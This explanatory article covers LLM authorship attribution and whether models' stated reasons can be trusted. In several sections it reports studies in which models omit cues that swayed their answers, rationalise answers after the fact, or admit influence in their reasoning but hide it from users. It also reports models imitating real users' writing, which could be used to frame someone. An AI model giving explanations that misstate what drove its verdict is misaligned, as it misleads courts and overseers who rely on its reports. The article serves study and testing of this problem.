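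To measure how well topic alone could identify an author, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 only five keywords about a new paper and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. One of the two was an author of the paper in 12 per cent of cases. The figure was 53 per cent with the title and abstract, and 76 per cent when the model was given the full text and asked who wrote it. The test had only 34 papers, and the question changed along with the input, but subject matter evidently accounted for much of the model's success.

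Topic helped Opus 5.5 less with journal reviews. It named the reviewer 2 per cent of the time from the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, compared with 28 per cent from the review itself. But a review contains its writer's technical opinions and favourite references as well as their style, and this comparison doesn't separate the effects of each.

In verification, an answer based on shared subject matter would be topic leakage. Nobody told these models to ignore the subject, so they could legitimately use it. The subject would help much less in identifying who wrote an essay if 200 students had answered the same question.

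### Familiarity

The best predictor of success was the model's rating of its familiarity with the author. Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username, had it rate its familiarity from 0 to 3 twice, and averaged the two ratings. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but it named the correct reviewer for 76 per cent of the reviews by people it rated 3.

Activity on Reddit had a similar effect. Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 2 per cent of comments by users with no other activity in that forum over a year, 13 per cent for those with up to 50 posts, and 69 per cent for those with more than 500. It identified the author of 4 per cent of stories by people with no profile on the book site Goodreads, and of all 34 stories by people whose books had at least 10,000 ratings there.

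The obvious explanation is that the training data included a lot of these people's writing, but nobody outside the companies can inspect it. The researchers counted how often reviewers' names appeared near the names of major AI conferences in an open collection of training data. This count correlated only weakly with Fable 5.2's success at naming them (0.31). The familiarity rating was more useful. For Opus 5.5, it separated the Reddit accounts the model could identify from the others with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for posting activity.

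The journalist Kelsey Piper had already found something similar with older models. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* reports that Claude correctly named Piper as the author of an unpublished school progress report, an unpublished fantasy novel and a college application essay written 15 years earlier. ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different wrong author for the progress report. Piper thought the method would work for writers with a large body of public work, but not for everyone.

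Fable 5.2 named the account behind 54 per cent of comments by Reddit users with 201 to 500 posts. Someone with 300 posts about programming isn't famous, so Mills's conclusion in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* now looks too optimistic.

### What the confidence levels mean

Fable 5.2's confidence was a good guide to which of its answers to believe. On the public texts, its average confidence was about 17 per cent, and 27 per cent of its answers were right. It gave a quarter of its answers a confidence of at least 25 per cent, and 87 per cent of those were right. These figures imply that about 7 per cent of the rest were right.

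The confidence levels are not probabilities. Fable 5.2 correctly named one journal reviewer with 27 per cent confidence, which a juror would naturally take to mean the answer was probably wrong. Other models used the scale differently. Of the answers given with at least 25 per cent confidence, 76 per cent were right for Opus 5.5, 53 per cent for Argon and 7 per cent for DeepSeek. An examiner would therefore have to calibrate each model separately, and again after each update.

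Fable 5.2 answered for roughly 3,100 public texts. Even with an accuracy of 87 per cent, about 100 of its more confident answers were wrong. Only 0.3 per cent of all its answers were both wrong and given with a confidence of 80 per cent or more.

The 87 per cent also depends on who wrote the texts, many of which came from active Reddit users and published authors. Among threats written mostly by people with no public writing, a smaller share of confident answers would be right, for the same reason that more of a screening tool's accusations are false where cheating is rare.

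To use a name as evidence in court, an expert would need a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(model names the suspect | suspect wrote it) / P(model names the suspect | someone else wrote it)

In an invented example, a model names the suspect for 60 per cent of the suspect's own posts and for 1 in 1,000 posts by other members of the same forum. The ratio is 0.60/0.001, or 600. But if the suspect is the forum's best-known member, the model might name them for 1 in 20 posts by others, and the ratio would be 12. The study doesn't report how often the model names each individual author for posts by other people. Measuring this would require known posts by the suspect and by many other people, the same material that an ordinary verification needs.

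### More reasoning, repeated runs and rewriting

Most current models have a setting for how long they reason before answering. Desai and colleagues varied this setting on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, and the table shows Fable 5.2's accuracy.

| Fable 5.2's familiarity with the account | Low | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 6.7% | 18.0% | 38.2% |
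| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 71.9% | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

Longer reasoning seems to help the model recall people who are only "a little familiar" to it. Only 19 accounts were in this group, so the figures are rough, but Opus 5.5 and Argon also improved most on such accounts. The main tests used Fable 5.2's high setting, so it could probably score above its 31 per cent on Reddit.

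The researchers also ran Fable 5.2 five times on the same Reddit comments. Its overall accuracy stayed between 29.9 and 31.1 per cent, but it gave the same answer every time for only 404 comments, a third of the total. Of those answers, 310 were right. Five matching answers were therefore wrong nearly a quarter of the time, and an examiner shouldn't treat them as five independent opinions.

Rewriting a text with AI only partly protected its author from being identified. When Argon rewrote texts to disguise their style while keeping the content, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41 to 16 per cent on private reviews and from 17 to 10 per cent on Reddit comments, but only from 35 to 31 per cent on research papers. Well-known authors remained easy to recognise. For 34 stories by people Opus 5.5 rated very familiar, it named the correct author 32 times before rewriting and 27.5 times afterwards, averaged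 over two rewritten versions.

The drop in accuracy is a rough guide to how much the answers depended on wording. It suggests that Opus 5.5 relied heavily on wording for the private reviews and mostly on content for the papers. But the rewritten texts also read like AI prose, and the prompt asked for a human author. This may have lowered accuracy too, since Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5 per cent of the journal reviews that Pangram labelled as AI-written.

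### Imitating Reddit users

A model that can recognise a person's writing can also imitate it. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a forum, had it write two comments in that user's style, and then had it name the author of each comment. The model had rated 166 accounts as familiar and identified them from real comments. For 74 of these (45 per cent), it named the imitated user as the author of at least one imitation. It did so for none of the 149 accounts that it had neither rated as familiar nor identified.

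The same model wrote the imitations and judged them, so this doesn't show that the comments would fool a person or a forensic verifier. In earlier tests, most imitations failed to fool verifiers. But an investigator can't rule out an impostor just because a chatbot has named the suspect. Someone who wanted to frame an active Reddit user wouldn't need to collect samples of the user's writing.

### People who have published little

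Most students and many suspects have published almost nothing under a name that a model could have learned. The results for unfamiliar writers suggest that a model would almost never name them, whether or not they wrote the text. If a model doesn't name a student, that is therefore no evidence that someone else wrote the essay.

The greater danger is that the model names someone who did not write the text. Fable 5.2 named an author for 93.1 per cent of documents, and most of its answers were wrong. If a tutor pastes in a student's essay on urban planning and the model names a well-known blogger on the subject, the tutor might conclude that the student had copied or bought the essay, when the model had only named the most similar writer in its training data.

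The method is more useful to police as a source of leads, particularly if the writer of a threat also posts often in a specialist forum. Investigators could collect the named person's writing and compare it with the threat in the usual way. They would also need other evidence, because the same similarities in style and subject matter that led the model to name the wrong person may also make that person's writing appear to match the threat.

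Results also depend on the software an investigator uses to access the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments through the programming interface used in the main tests, but for 323 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In an early run, Claude Code also quoted the account holder's email address when attributing a text the account holder had written. An expert who tests a model with their own writing should therefore make sure that the software hasn't given the model their identity.

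### Did asking for reasons improve the answers?

In September 2026 the *New Yorker* published the story "Lost Child". Fable 5.2 correctly named Joyce Carol Oates as the author, with 93 per cent confidence. It listed the story's theme and style as the decisive factors, including sentences that lack subjects or open with "For", and menacing speech without quotation marks. A reader can find these features in the story. But Oates has published a great deal, and the model might have recognised her prose from hundreds of small patterns that no list of reasons would mention.

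In a published reply from the study's AI-detection part, the evidence and the decisive factor come before the verdict, so they could have influenced it. The prompt for naming authors was a slightly modified version of the AI-detection prompt, so the reasons probably came first there too.

The models judged separately whether AI had written a text's prose and whether AI had supplied its ideas. Asking for structured reasoning raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on ideas from 92.0 to 96.6 per cent, but its accuracy on prose barely changed, going from 88.8 to 88.5 per cent.

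For naming authors, the study compared the full prompt with a short one that asked only for the author and a confidence level. The table shows Fable 5.2's results on 500 texts of each kind, chosen to include many by writers familiar to the model.

| Texts and prompt | Names given | Correct names | Share of names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments, short prompt | 296 | 157 | 53% |
| Reddit comments, full prompt | 480 | 181 | 38% |
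| Journal reviews, short prompt | 294 | 128 | 44% |
| Journal reviews, full prompt | 442 | 134 | 30% |

With the full prompt, the model gave a few more correct names and many more wrong ones. On the journal reviews, it gave 148 more names but only six more correct answers. The two prompts differ in other ways, so the request for observations may not have caused either change. The few extra correct answers are also poor evidence that writing out reasons helped the model recognise authors.

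### True claims and relevant topics

Desai and colleagues also checked whether the explanations were accurate. Four models, not including Fable 5.2, had explained their answers for 5,000 ICML reviews. Argon picked out claims about the outside world, such as what a researcher had published, and checked a sample of them with Google Search. It judged 95.9 per cent of 5,414 checkable claims to be supported. Some of the claims were Argon's own, so the check was not fully independent.

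This is a good result for factual accuracy, but it covers only a small part of the explanations. Argon found 8,448 such claims among 107,645 observations. Most of the other observations described the review itself or speculated about the reviewer, and the search didn't test those.

A true claim may also have had no effect on the answer, like the commas in the rationale about Ruth and Tom, because a model can recall facts about a person after choosing a name. The four models named the right ICML reviewer between 5 and 49 per cent of the time, so many of the true claims were probably given as evidence for the wrong person.

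The researchers also had GPT-6.1 Sol sort the explanations by topic. Correct answers more often cited content, such as technical reasoning or references to earlier work, while wrong answers more often mentioned the general structure of a review. For Fable 5.2, the correlation between mentioning structure and being right was −0.36.

The models may have recognised reviewers by their technical reasoning, but the correlation could also come from differences in how detailed the reviews were. A detailed review with unusual references contains more that a model can use to identify the reviewer, and more that it can mention in its explanation. A bland review contains little of either, so the model writes about the layout instead. The correlation would appear even if the models had no access to how they had reached the name when they wrote their explanations. It may still be useful as a warning, since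 a lawyer who sees an explanation full of remarks about layout has some reason to doubt the name.

The decisive reason was also less stable than the rest of the explanation. When Opus 5.5 judged the same 200 texts three times, the overlap between its lists of evidence was 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overlap between the factors it called decisive was 0.73. If an expert told a court which clue was decisive, a second run on the same text could easily produce a different one.

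### Changing the dates

One experiment tested whether a possible reason affected the verdict, though the task was detecting AI text, not naming authors. A date would be a sensible reason to call a text human, because a modern chatbot can't have written a text from 2015. The researchers took 190 documents that mentioned a year, changed every year to 2026 except in web addresses and paper identifiers, and ran the models again.

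Models sometimes change their verdict on an unaltered text, so the researchers also ran the originals twice. The table shows how many of the 190 verdicts changed.

| Model | Ideas, years changed | Ideas, same text rerun | Prose, years changed | Prose, same text rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30 | 11 | 22 | 15 |

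For the first three models, changing the years made no more difference than running the same text twice. DeepSeek's results show that the test can detect a real effect. Of its 30 changed verdicts on ideas, 29 switched to AI, as one would expect if the old dates had made it more likely to answer that a human was responsible.

Opus 5.5's verdicts therefore rarely depended on the dates in the text, so an explanation that presented a date as decisive would usually be misleading. But a date can contribute to a verdict without being necessary for it. A text from 2015 may also mention people and events from that year, or have so many human traits that removing any one of them would not change the verdict. An explanation that listed the date as one reason among several could still be fair.

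The researchers chose the 190 documents because they mentioned a year, whether or not Opus 5.5 had cited it. Only 76 were written entirely by humans, and Opus 5.5 may have cited the date in only a few of those. A sharper test would use only texts where the model had called the date decisive, and would report changes in its score as well as its verdict.

The result also isn't evidence that any other reason, such as clumsy grammar or an unusual idea, can be trusted. Desai and colleagues did not run a comparable test of individual reasons for naming an author. For example, they could have changed only the sentences in "Lost Child" that open with "For" and checked whether Fable 5.2 still named Oates with the same confidence.

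## Tests of whether a stated reason drove the verdict

The basic way to test a stated reason is to change the feature it cites, leave the rest of the text alone and ask the model again. If a model cites semicolons and gives the same verdict without them, the verdict probably didn't depend on them. A defence expert could run this test without knowing how the model works, but would need access to the same model. It is hard to change one feature of a text without changing others.

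### Removing the cited evidence, or keeping nothing else

In an invented example, a verifier compares two anonymous letters to a council about a planned car park. It gives a score of 0.82 for "same author", where anything above 0.5 is a match, and cites the semicolons and British spelling in both letters. An analyst replaces the semicolons with full stops, changes the spelling to American, and runs the verifier again. The score falls to 0.80.

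Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the cited evidence is missing:

comprehensiveness = s(full texts) − s(texts without the cited evidence)

Here it is 0.82 − 0.80, or 0.02. Sufficiency comes from the opposite edit, which keeps the cited evidence and hides everything else:

sufficiency = s(full texts) − s(cited evidence alone)

The analyst could mask every word except those with a British spelling, and leave the semicolons in place. If the score is then 0.52, sufficiency is 0.30. (For a verdict of "different authors", s would be the score for that verdict.)

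If the semicolons and spelling had driven the verdict, comprehensiveness would be high and sufficiency would be close to zero. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value means that the evidence is sufficient. Some researchers also reverse both scales. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) treats high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness as the signs of a faithful explanation. A lawyer who reads that a tool has "low comprehensiveness" therefore needs to check which convention its developers used.

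An analyst needs both measures because either one alone can mislead. If the letters share ten unusual habits, removing two of them may hardly change the score, even though those two alone would have been enough for a match.

The analyst also has to edit both letters. Removing the semicolons from only one turns a similarity into a difference, which might lower the score. That drop would show that the verifier responds to semicolons, but not that it relied on them in the original comparison.

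### Changing the subject, the order and the background

Next, the analyst rewrites one letter to complain about a library closure, keeping its sentence structure, punctuation and spelling. The score drops to 0.41, which reverses the verdict. The table lists further checks.

| Version of the letters | Score for "same author" |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 |
| No semicolons or British spelling in either letter | 0.80 |
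| Only the semicolons and British-spelled words | 0.52 |
| One letter rewritten about the library | 0.41 |
| Both letters rewritten about the library | 0.81 |
| One letter reworded, but still about the car park | 0.79 |
| Original letters in the reverse order | 0.81 |

The rationale describes the letters accurately but doesn't explain the verdict. The verdict depended on the letters sharing a subject, whether that was the car park or the library. The rationale doesn't mention this dependence, which is called topic leakage.

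The verdict that one person wrote the letters may still be right, but the score is now poor evidence for it. The verifier may also take semicolons into account but give more weight to the shared subject. The analyst could check by removing the semicolons and British spelling from the pair about different subjects. If the score fell from 0.41 to 0.25, the verifier would evidently use these features when the letters don't share a subject.

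The simplest check is to reverse the order of the two letters, since their order has nothing to do with who wrote them. If the score had fallen to 0.45, no rationale about style could have explained the difference. Passing the test is only weak evidence that style drove the verdict, because a verifier that relied only on subject matter would also pass.

The analyst can also add a cue to the prompt. Suppose the verifier answers "different authors" for another pair of letters, but switches to "same author" when told that the detective is sure one person wrote both. If the new rationale discusses only punctuation, it omits the cue that changed the verdict.

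### How an edit can mislead

Replacing the semicolons with commas would have produced comma splices, a conspicuous habit that both letters would then share. American spelling may look odd in a letter that mentions a solicitor and a car park. Such oddities may themselves change a verifier's score, so a change doesn't necessarily mean that the missing feature mattered. The version with nearly every word masked is the worst case because it resembles nothing a person would write, so the score of 0.52 is weak evidence of how the verifier handles real letters.

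A chatbot that rewrites the letter about the car park may replace the writer's style with its own, so the table includes a letter that the same chatbot reworded without changing the subject. That letter scored 0.79, which suggests that rewording alone did little to lower the score. If it had scored 0.45, the fall to 0.41 would have been almost no evidence that the subject affected the verdict.

An edit to the prompt can also change two things at once. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own experiment. The prompt included an expert's supposed opinion, and the edit changed which answer the expert favoured but not which answer the model had to explain. The edit therefore also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer being explained, and the design couldn't separate the two effects.

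Scores also vary between runs, so a change of 0.02 may be noise. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, set a stricter standard than most. They had an AI agent look for the causes of unexpected behaviour in language models by editing prompts and collecting 30 responses to each version. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15.

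In one example, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When an agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred only once in 30. The code still did the same thing, so the original names clearly caused the mistake. Edits to prose rarely preserve meaning this exactly. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost only one or two dollars, so an expert witness could hardly cite cost as a reason not to run one.

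### Tests on authorship rationales

No known published study has directly tested an authorship rationale by removing a cited feature from a pair of texts and having the verifier score the pair again.

Researchers have mostly evaluated these rationales in other ways, such as human ratings or checks that the reasons agree with the label. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024) asked annotators whether an explanation left out critical information. The annotators could judge whether it omitted a feature of the text, but not whether it omitted something the model used. In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) noted that only one of the language-model studies of authorship they reviewed had examined which features the models used, and that study, by Huang and colleagues, did so just by asking the models.

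The closest thing to a direct test is the experiment on AI-text detection in which three frontier models hardly ever changed their verdicts when the dates in a text changed. Desai and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 5.5 argued in 9.5 per cent of its explanations of wholly human texts that the text was older than language models. When it made the same argument about prose that AI had written from a person's ideas, it was right about the prose only 35.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.3 per cent for such texts generally.

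The dates appear to have misled Opus 5.5, but the experiment can't establish whether they did. If changing the dates rarely changes the verdict, the model may have judged the prose to be human-written on other grounds and cited the date in support.

Telling a model to ignore a feature of a text is a weaker test than removing that feature. When Schmidt and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to disregard the subject of Latin sermons, its accuracy with the basic prompt fell from 72 to 68 per cent, and the share of true matches it accepted fell from 45 to 37 per cent. The model may have been using the subject and stopped, or the instruction may have made it more reluctant to call any pair a match. Rewriting one sermon in each pair on a different theme would be a better test, but doing so in convincing fifth-century Latin may not be possible.

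Asking a model to explain a mistake afterwards is no better. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, who were aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and three of the models attributed it to an adult at least 80 per cent of the time. Lee then revealed the truth and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations, but it had the lowest accuracy of the six, at 23 per cent, and the highest average confidence, at 88 per cent. The study used only three texts, so it can't show how common this is, but it gives good reason not to treat a frank explanation as a sign of sound judgement.

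### What models rely on when they recognise an author

Hicke and Mimno tested what affects a model's verdicts without asking for its reasons. They trained language models to name which of 27 novelists had written a passage of 20 to 50 words. The passages came from 81 novels published between 1839 and 1937, and they left one novel by each author out of the training data. On passages from these novels, the two best models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 XL, named the right author roughly 24 per cent of the time, about 6.5 times as often as chance.

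The researchers then altered the test passages. Removing capitals or punctuation lowered accuracy slightly, and hiding proper nouns, such as characters' names, also had a fairly small effect. Accuracy fell most when they shuffled the words or masked "stop words", which are common words such as pronouns and conjunctions. After shuffling, Flan-T5 did worse than a simple classifier that ignores word order.

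Hicke and Mimno also masked the same number of words at random, and accuracy fell even further than it had for stop words, by about 8 per cent more for Llama and 0.5 per cent more for Flan-T5. The drop for stop words therefore came largely from how much text was missing, and does not by itself confirm the old view that function words reveal an author. A rationale that credited an author's "distinctive function words" could score well on comprehensiveness just because those words make up so much of the passage. In the car park example, the analyst should also make an equal number of unrelated small edits to the letters and check that they lower the score by less.

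*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) also concluded that both kinds of word matter. Models trained only on an author's content words were significantly worse at telling authors apart than models trained on the intact texts.

Llama could name the author of 33 per cent of the passages before any training on the task, so some of its success did not come from analysing style. Flan-T5 could name the author of only one passage. Llama was especially good at Dickens, at 88 per cent. Of the 134 Dickens passages it identified correctly after training, it had already identified 133 beforehand. If a model like this explained such an answer by pointing to Dickens's rhythm and irony, the explanation might be true of the passage, but the model could have reached the answer by recalling the book.

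These models are small by today's standards, and their task was to identify which novelist wrote a text rather than to verify whether two texts had the same author. Still, the importance of word order is a problem for rationales, because semicolons are much easier to cite than hundreds of slight preferences about which word follows which.

### Planted cues

The best evidence that models leave out what influenced them comes from planting cues, because the experimenter then knows what the explanation should mention. Turpin and colleagues popularised the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added cues to questions, such as a suggested answer, and found that a model's step-by-step reasoning often failed to mention a cue that had changed its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that models that reason at length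 before answering also often used hints without acknowledging them.

The models in both studies are now old, but the problem persists. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, each accompanied by a user's tentative suggestion of an answer. Each reply had to end with a line naming any information the answer depended on, or "none".

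To test whether a suggestion had influenced the model's answer, the researchers asked each question four more times without it. When the model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if that answer appeared at most once in the four reruns, and as making no difference if it appeared at least three times. If it appeared twice, the result was too uncertain to score. An examiner could use the same rule to check whether a detective's opinion had influenced a verdict on authorship.

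Wrong suggestions changed the models' answers in only 0.6 to 5.9 per cent of cases on trivia and 3.1 to 11.8 per cent on misconceptions. When they did, nine of the eleven models credited the suggestion only 1 to 31 per cent of the time. The figure was 10 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol.

GPT-5 mini credited 71 per cent of influential suggestions, but also 65 per cent of those that had made no difference. Its acknowledgement therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 0.71/0.65, or about 1.1, and is almost no evidence of whether a suggestion mattered. GPT-5.5 credited 55 and 23 per cent respectively, a ratio of about 2.4.

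How often a model's reasoning mentions following a cue also depends on the cue's form and source. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open models with material that revealed a person's preferences, such as political views. The material either summarised the preference or consisted of raw emails or notes from which the model had to infer it, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. Among answers that matched the preference, a decision to follow it appeared in every model's reasoning less often when the material was raw than when it was summarised, and less often when it came from a tool than from the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between the user's message and the tool by at most 7 percentage points.

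If an AI agent opens a case file containing detectives' emails about their suspect, the emails could influence its verdict on who wrote a threatening letter without appearing in its reasoning. The safest precaution is to keep the file away from the agent.

Explanations can also stress things that hardly mattered. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) changed details in scenarios that called for a decision, and found that models' rationales left out some factors that changed the decision and emphasised others that had little influence. It also cautions that a changed number is easier to name than a change in wording. Similarly, a missing semicolon might be easier for an authorship model to report than a shift in tone.

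### Answers with reasons attached afterwards

Results from tests with planted hints may not carry over to ordinary explanations. A hint isn't a feature of anyone's writing, and a model that conceals one might still report accurately whether semicolons influenced its verdict. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points in tests with hints, but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

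Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models questions in both directions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This is post-hoc rationalisation, in which a model reaches an answer for some other reason and then produces an argument for it.

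The same test would work for authorship. An examiner could ask in one session whether the same person wrote two letters, and in another whether different people did. If the model answered yes both times, citing the shared semicolons first and the different greetings second, neither rationale could be trusted. Consistent answers would show only that the wording of the question hadn't decided the verdict.

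### Training a model to report what changed its answer

Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with a method called CREDIT. They had a model answer questions with and without a piece of information, and recorded whether the information changed the answer. They then fine-tuned the model on its own replies, after rewriting only the final line of each to name the information if it had changed the answer, or to say "none" otherwise.

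The table gives results for Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Balanced accuracy averages how often the model credits an influential suggestion and how often it leaves out one that made no difference. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Version of the model | Influential suggestions omitted | Other suggestions wrongly credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 100% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Told to name only what changed its answer | 96% | 3% | 0.51 |
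| Trained to admit influence in its reasoning: final answer | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| The same model: reasoning | 20% | 32% | 0.74 |
| CREDIT | 14% | 14% | 0.86 |

The third and fourth rows show that the model often acknowledged the suggestion in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer to the user. A court that sees only the final answer could miss that admission.

CREDIT did much better, though it was still wrong in about one in six cases across several types of information. It also needed varied training. When the researchers trained the model only on users' suggestions, its balanced accuracy for search results and other tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training a verifier to report when a detective's opinion swayed its verdict might therefore not make it any better at reporting when the subject of the letters did. Zhou and colleagues warn that users may take "none" as proof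 that a model answered independently, and recommend rerunning the model without the information when the stakes are high.

Nobody is known to have trained an authorship verifier this way. It seems feasible, because a program could change the subject, spelling or punctuation of thousands of pairs of texts and record which edits changed the verdict. The verifier could then learn to report the features that affected its verdict. The hard part would be making so many edits natural enough to learn from.

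### Can these explanations be faithful at all?

Zeng and colleagues argue that nobody can faithfully explain the predictions of large language models. In their view, a model that lists stylistic features is generating more text, which doesn't show how the model linked those features to an author.

A model's written reasoning may sometimes be part of how it reaches its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer did not depend on the written reasoning, these changes would have no effect. The results varied with the model and the task, so there is no single figure for how much models depend on what they write.

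An examiner could run such a test by editing the verifier's reasoning instead of the letters. The examiner would stop the verifier after it wrote "both letters use semicolons", change this to "only the first letter uses semicolons", and let it continue. If the verdict then changed in most runs, the sentence about semicolons would have mattered. Leaving the letters unchanged avoids unnatural texts, but the verifier might correct the false sentence as it continued. The test also requires software that lets the examiner edit the reasoning, which isn't always possible with hosted models.

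The reply doesn't apply to InstructAV, which gives its verdict before its explanation. And even if a model can't reach its verdict without writing out its reasoning, that reasoning may be incomplete. A verifier could need to write its paragraph about punctuation to reach its verdict, but also rely on the texts' shared subject without mentioning it.

The other reply is that faithfulness comes in degrees. Zeng and colleagues accept this for their own system, since they calculate how much of each score comes from traceable features. They can do this because each score is the sum of two known numbers. A chatbot's verdict does not come from a comparable sum, so researchers have to estimate each feature's influence by editing the input and rerunning the model.

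Much of the disagreement depends on what an explanation is supposed to describe. Zeng and colleagues have the stronger case if it has to describe the computation inside the model, since none of these experiments shows that a written rationale does so. Even Zhou and colleagues say their results are not evidence of introspection. But "cannot" is too strong if an explanation only has to identify what would have changed the answer, because CREDIT's statements do this far better than chance.

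The second meaning is probably more useful to a court. A defendant wants to know whether the verdict would have been different if the letters had been about different subjects, and doesn't need a description of the neural network. No authorship verifier is known to have passed such a test, so for now courts should follow the advice of Zeng and colleagues and assume that a rationale is unfaithful until someone has tested it.

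Examiners can make testing easier by asking for a different kind of explanation. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two that anyone can check: a list of the words that mattered most, and an edit to the text that should change the model's own answer. For example, an examiner could ask the verifier to alter the letters just enough to get a verdict of "different authors", then submit the altered letters in a new session. If the verifier removed the semicolons and the new verdict was still "same author", the edit would have failed to change the verdict as the verifier predicted.

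### Reading a model's internal activity

A more ambitious approach is to examine a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces internally as it processes a text. Researchers have built tools that translate activations into words or recognisable concepts. If such a tool could show that "car park" led to the verdict and "semicolon" didn't, there would be no need to test the explanation by editing the letters.

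Karvonen and colleagues tested three of these tools on two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 8B. One answers questions about a model's activations, another describes them in prose, and the third breaks them down into labelled features. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a record of how one of the models behaved and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had it predict whether the edit would change the behaviour, sometimes from the record alone and sometimes with the help of a tool.

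None of the tools improved the predictions. The researchers got the same result when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for each tool.

The tools usually identified both the concept in the edit and the behaviour in question, but not the connection between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the tool that writes descriptions stated a causal link only 0.6 per cent of the time. For the letters, such a tool might report that the verifier had detected British spelling, semicolons, car parks and a single author. The examiner would still have to guess which of the first three had led to the single-author verdict.

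*Represented but misread* (2026) argues that the later stages of training can change how a model turns its internal representations into an answer while leaving the representations largely intact. Finding a feature inside a model therefore doesn't prove that the answer depended on it. Hicke and Mimno had similar trouble with Shapley values, which divide credit for an answer among the words of a text. The words with the highest average influence were mostly rare words and names, while those with the highest total influence were the most common words in the novels. Neither list was very informative about an author's style.

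The test by Karvonen and colleagues doesn't rule out better tools. It left out methods that alter activations to see what happens, because these come close to running the experiment that Opus 4.8 was supposed to predict. The same kinds of tool have helped researchers uncover behaviour deliberately trained into a model, but they can't yet show why a verifier gave its verdict on a particular pair of letters.

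Tests that read a model's activations are also unavailable to most people who would need them. A defence expert can't read the activations of a hosted model, because only the provider has them. But the expert can send the model a version of the letters about a library.

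## Residualized similarity: a score that can be traced to features

To find out why a chatbot matched two letters, an examiner has to edit them and ask again, because the verdict isn't based on features the examiner can count. Residualized similarity, a verification method from Zeng and colleagues, starts with a score calculated from countable grammatical features of both texts. A neural network then predicts how far that score is from the right answer, and the system adds the prediction to the score. Anyone can recompute the feature-based score and see how large the neural network's correction is.

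### Counting features with Gram2vec

A program called Gram2vec counts how often each of 680 features appears in a text (Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow, *Gram2Vec*, 2024). The features fall into nine groups, including letters, punctuation marks, function words and constructions such as the passive. Almost half of them (324) are pairs of adjacent parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a proper noun.

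Like Delta, Gram2vec measures each rate in standard deviations from an average, which it takes from a background collection. These z-scores help avoid the mistake CAVE made with the stray quotation marks in the fan-fiction texts, because a text with a typical number of them would get a z-score near zero.

The program then calculates the cosine similarity of the two texts' z-scores, a and b:

s = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

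The result is between −1 and 1. Suppose Gram2vec counted only semicolons and exclamation marks, and Ruth's bread text had z-scores of 2 and −1. If her bicycle text had 1 and −2, the cosine would be (2 + 2)/5, or 0.8. If Tom's text had −1 and 2, its cosine with Ruth's bread text would be −0.8.

A defence expert can reproduce the cosine with the same background texts and the same version of spaCy, the program that labels each word's part of speech and grammatical role. Such programs make mistakes, and the expert's calculation will repeat them rather than correct them.

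Gram2vec isn't very accurate on its own. In an attribution test by Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow, its equal error rate was 27.6 per cent, compared with 15.5 per cent for the neural network LUAR. A weighted combination of the two had an equal error rate of 15.1 per cent.

### What LUAR compares

LUAR turns a text, or several texts by one person, into an embedding of 512 numbers. In *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) trained their main version on comments by a million Reddit users. Training moved the embeddings of one person's comments closer together and those of different people's comments further apart.

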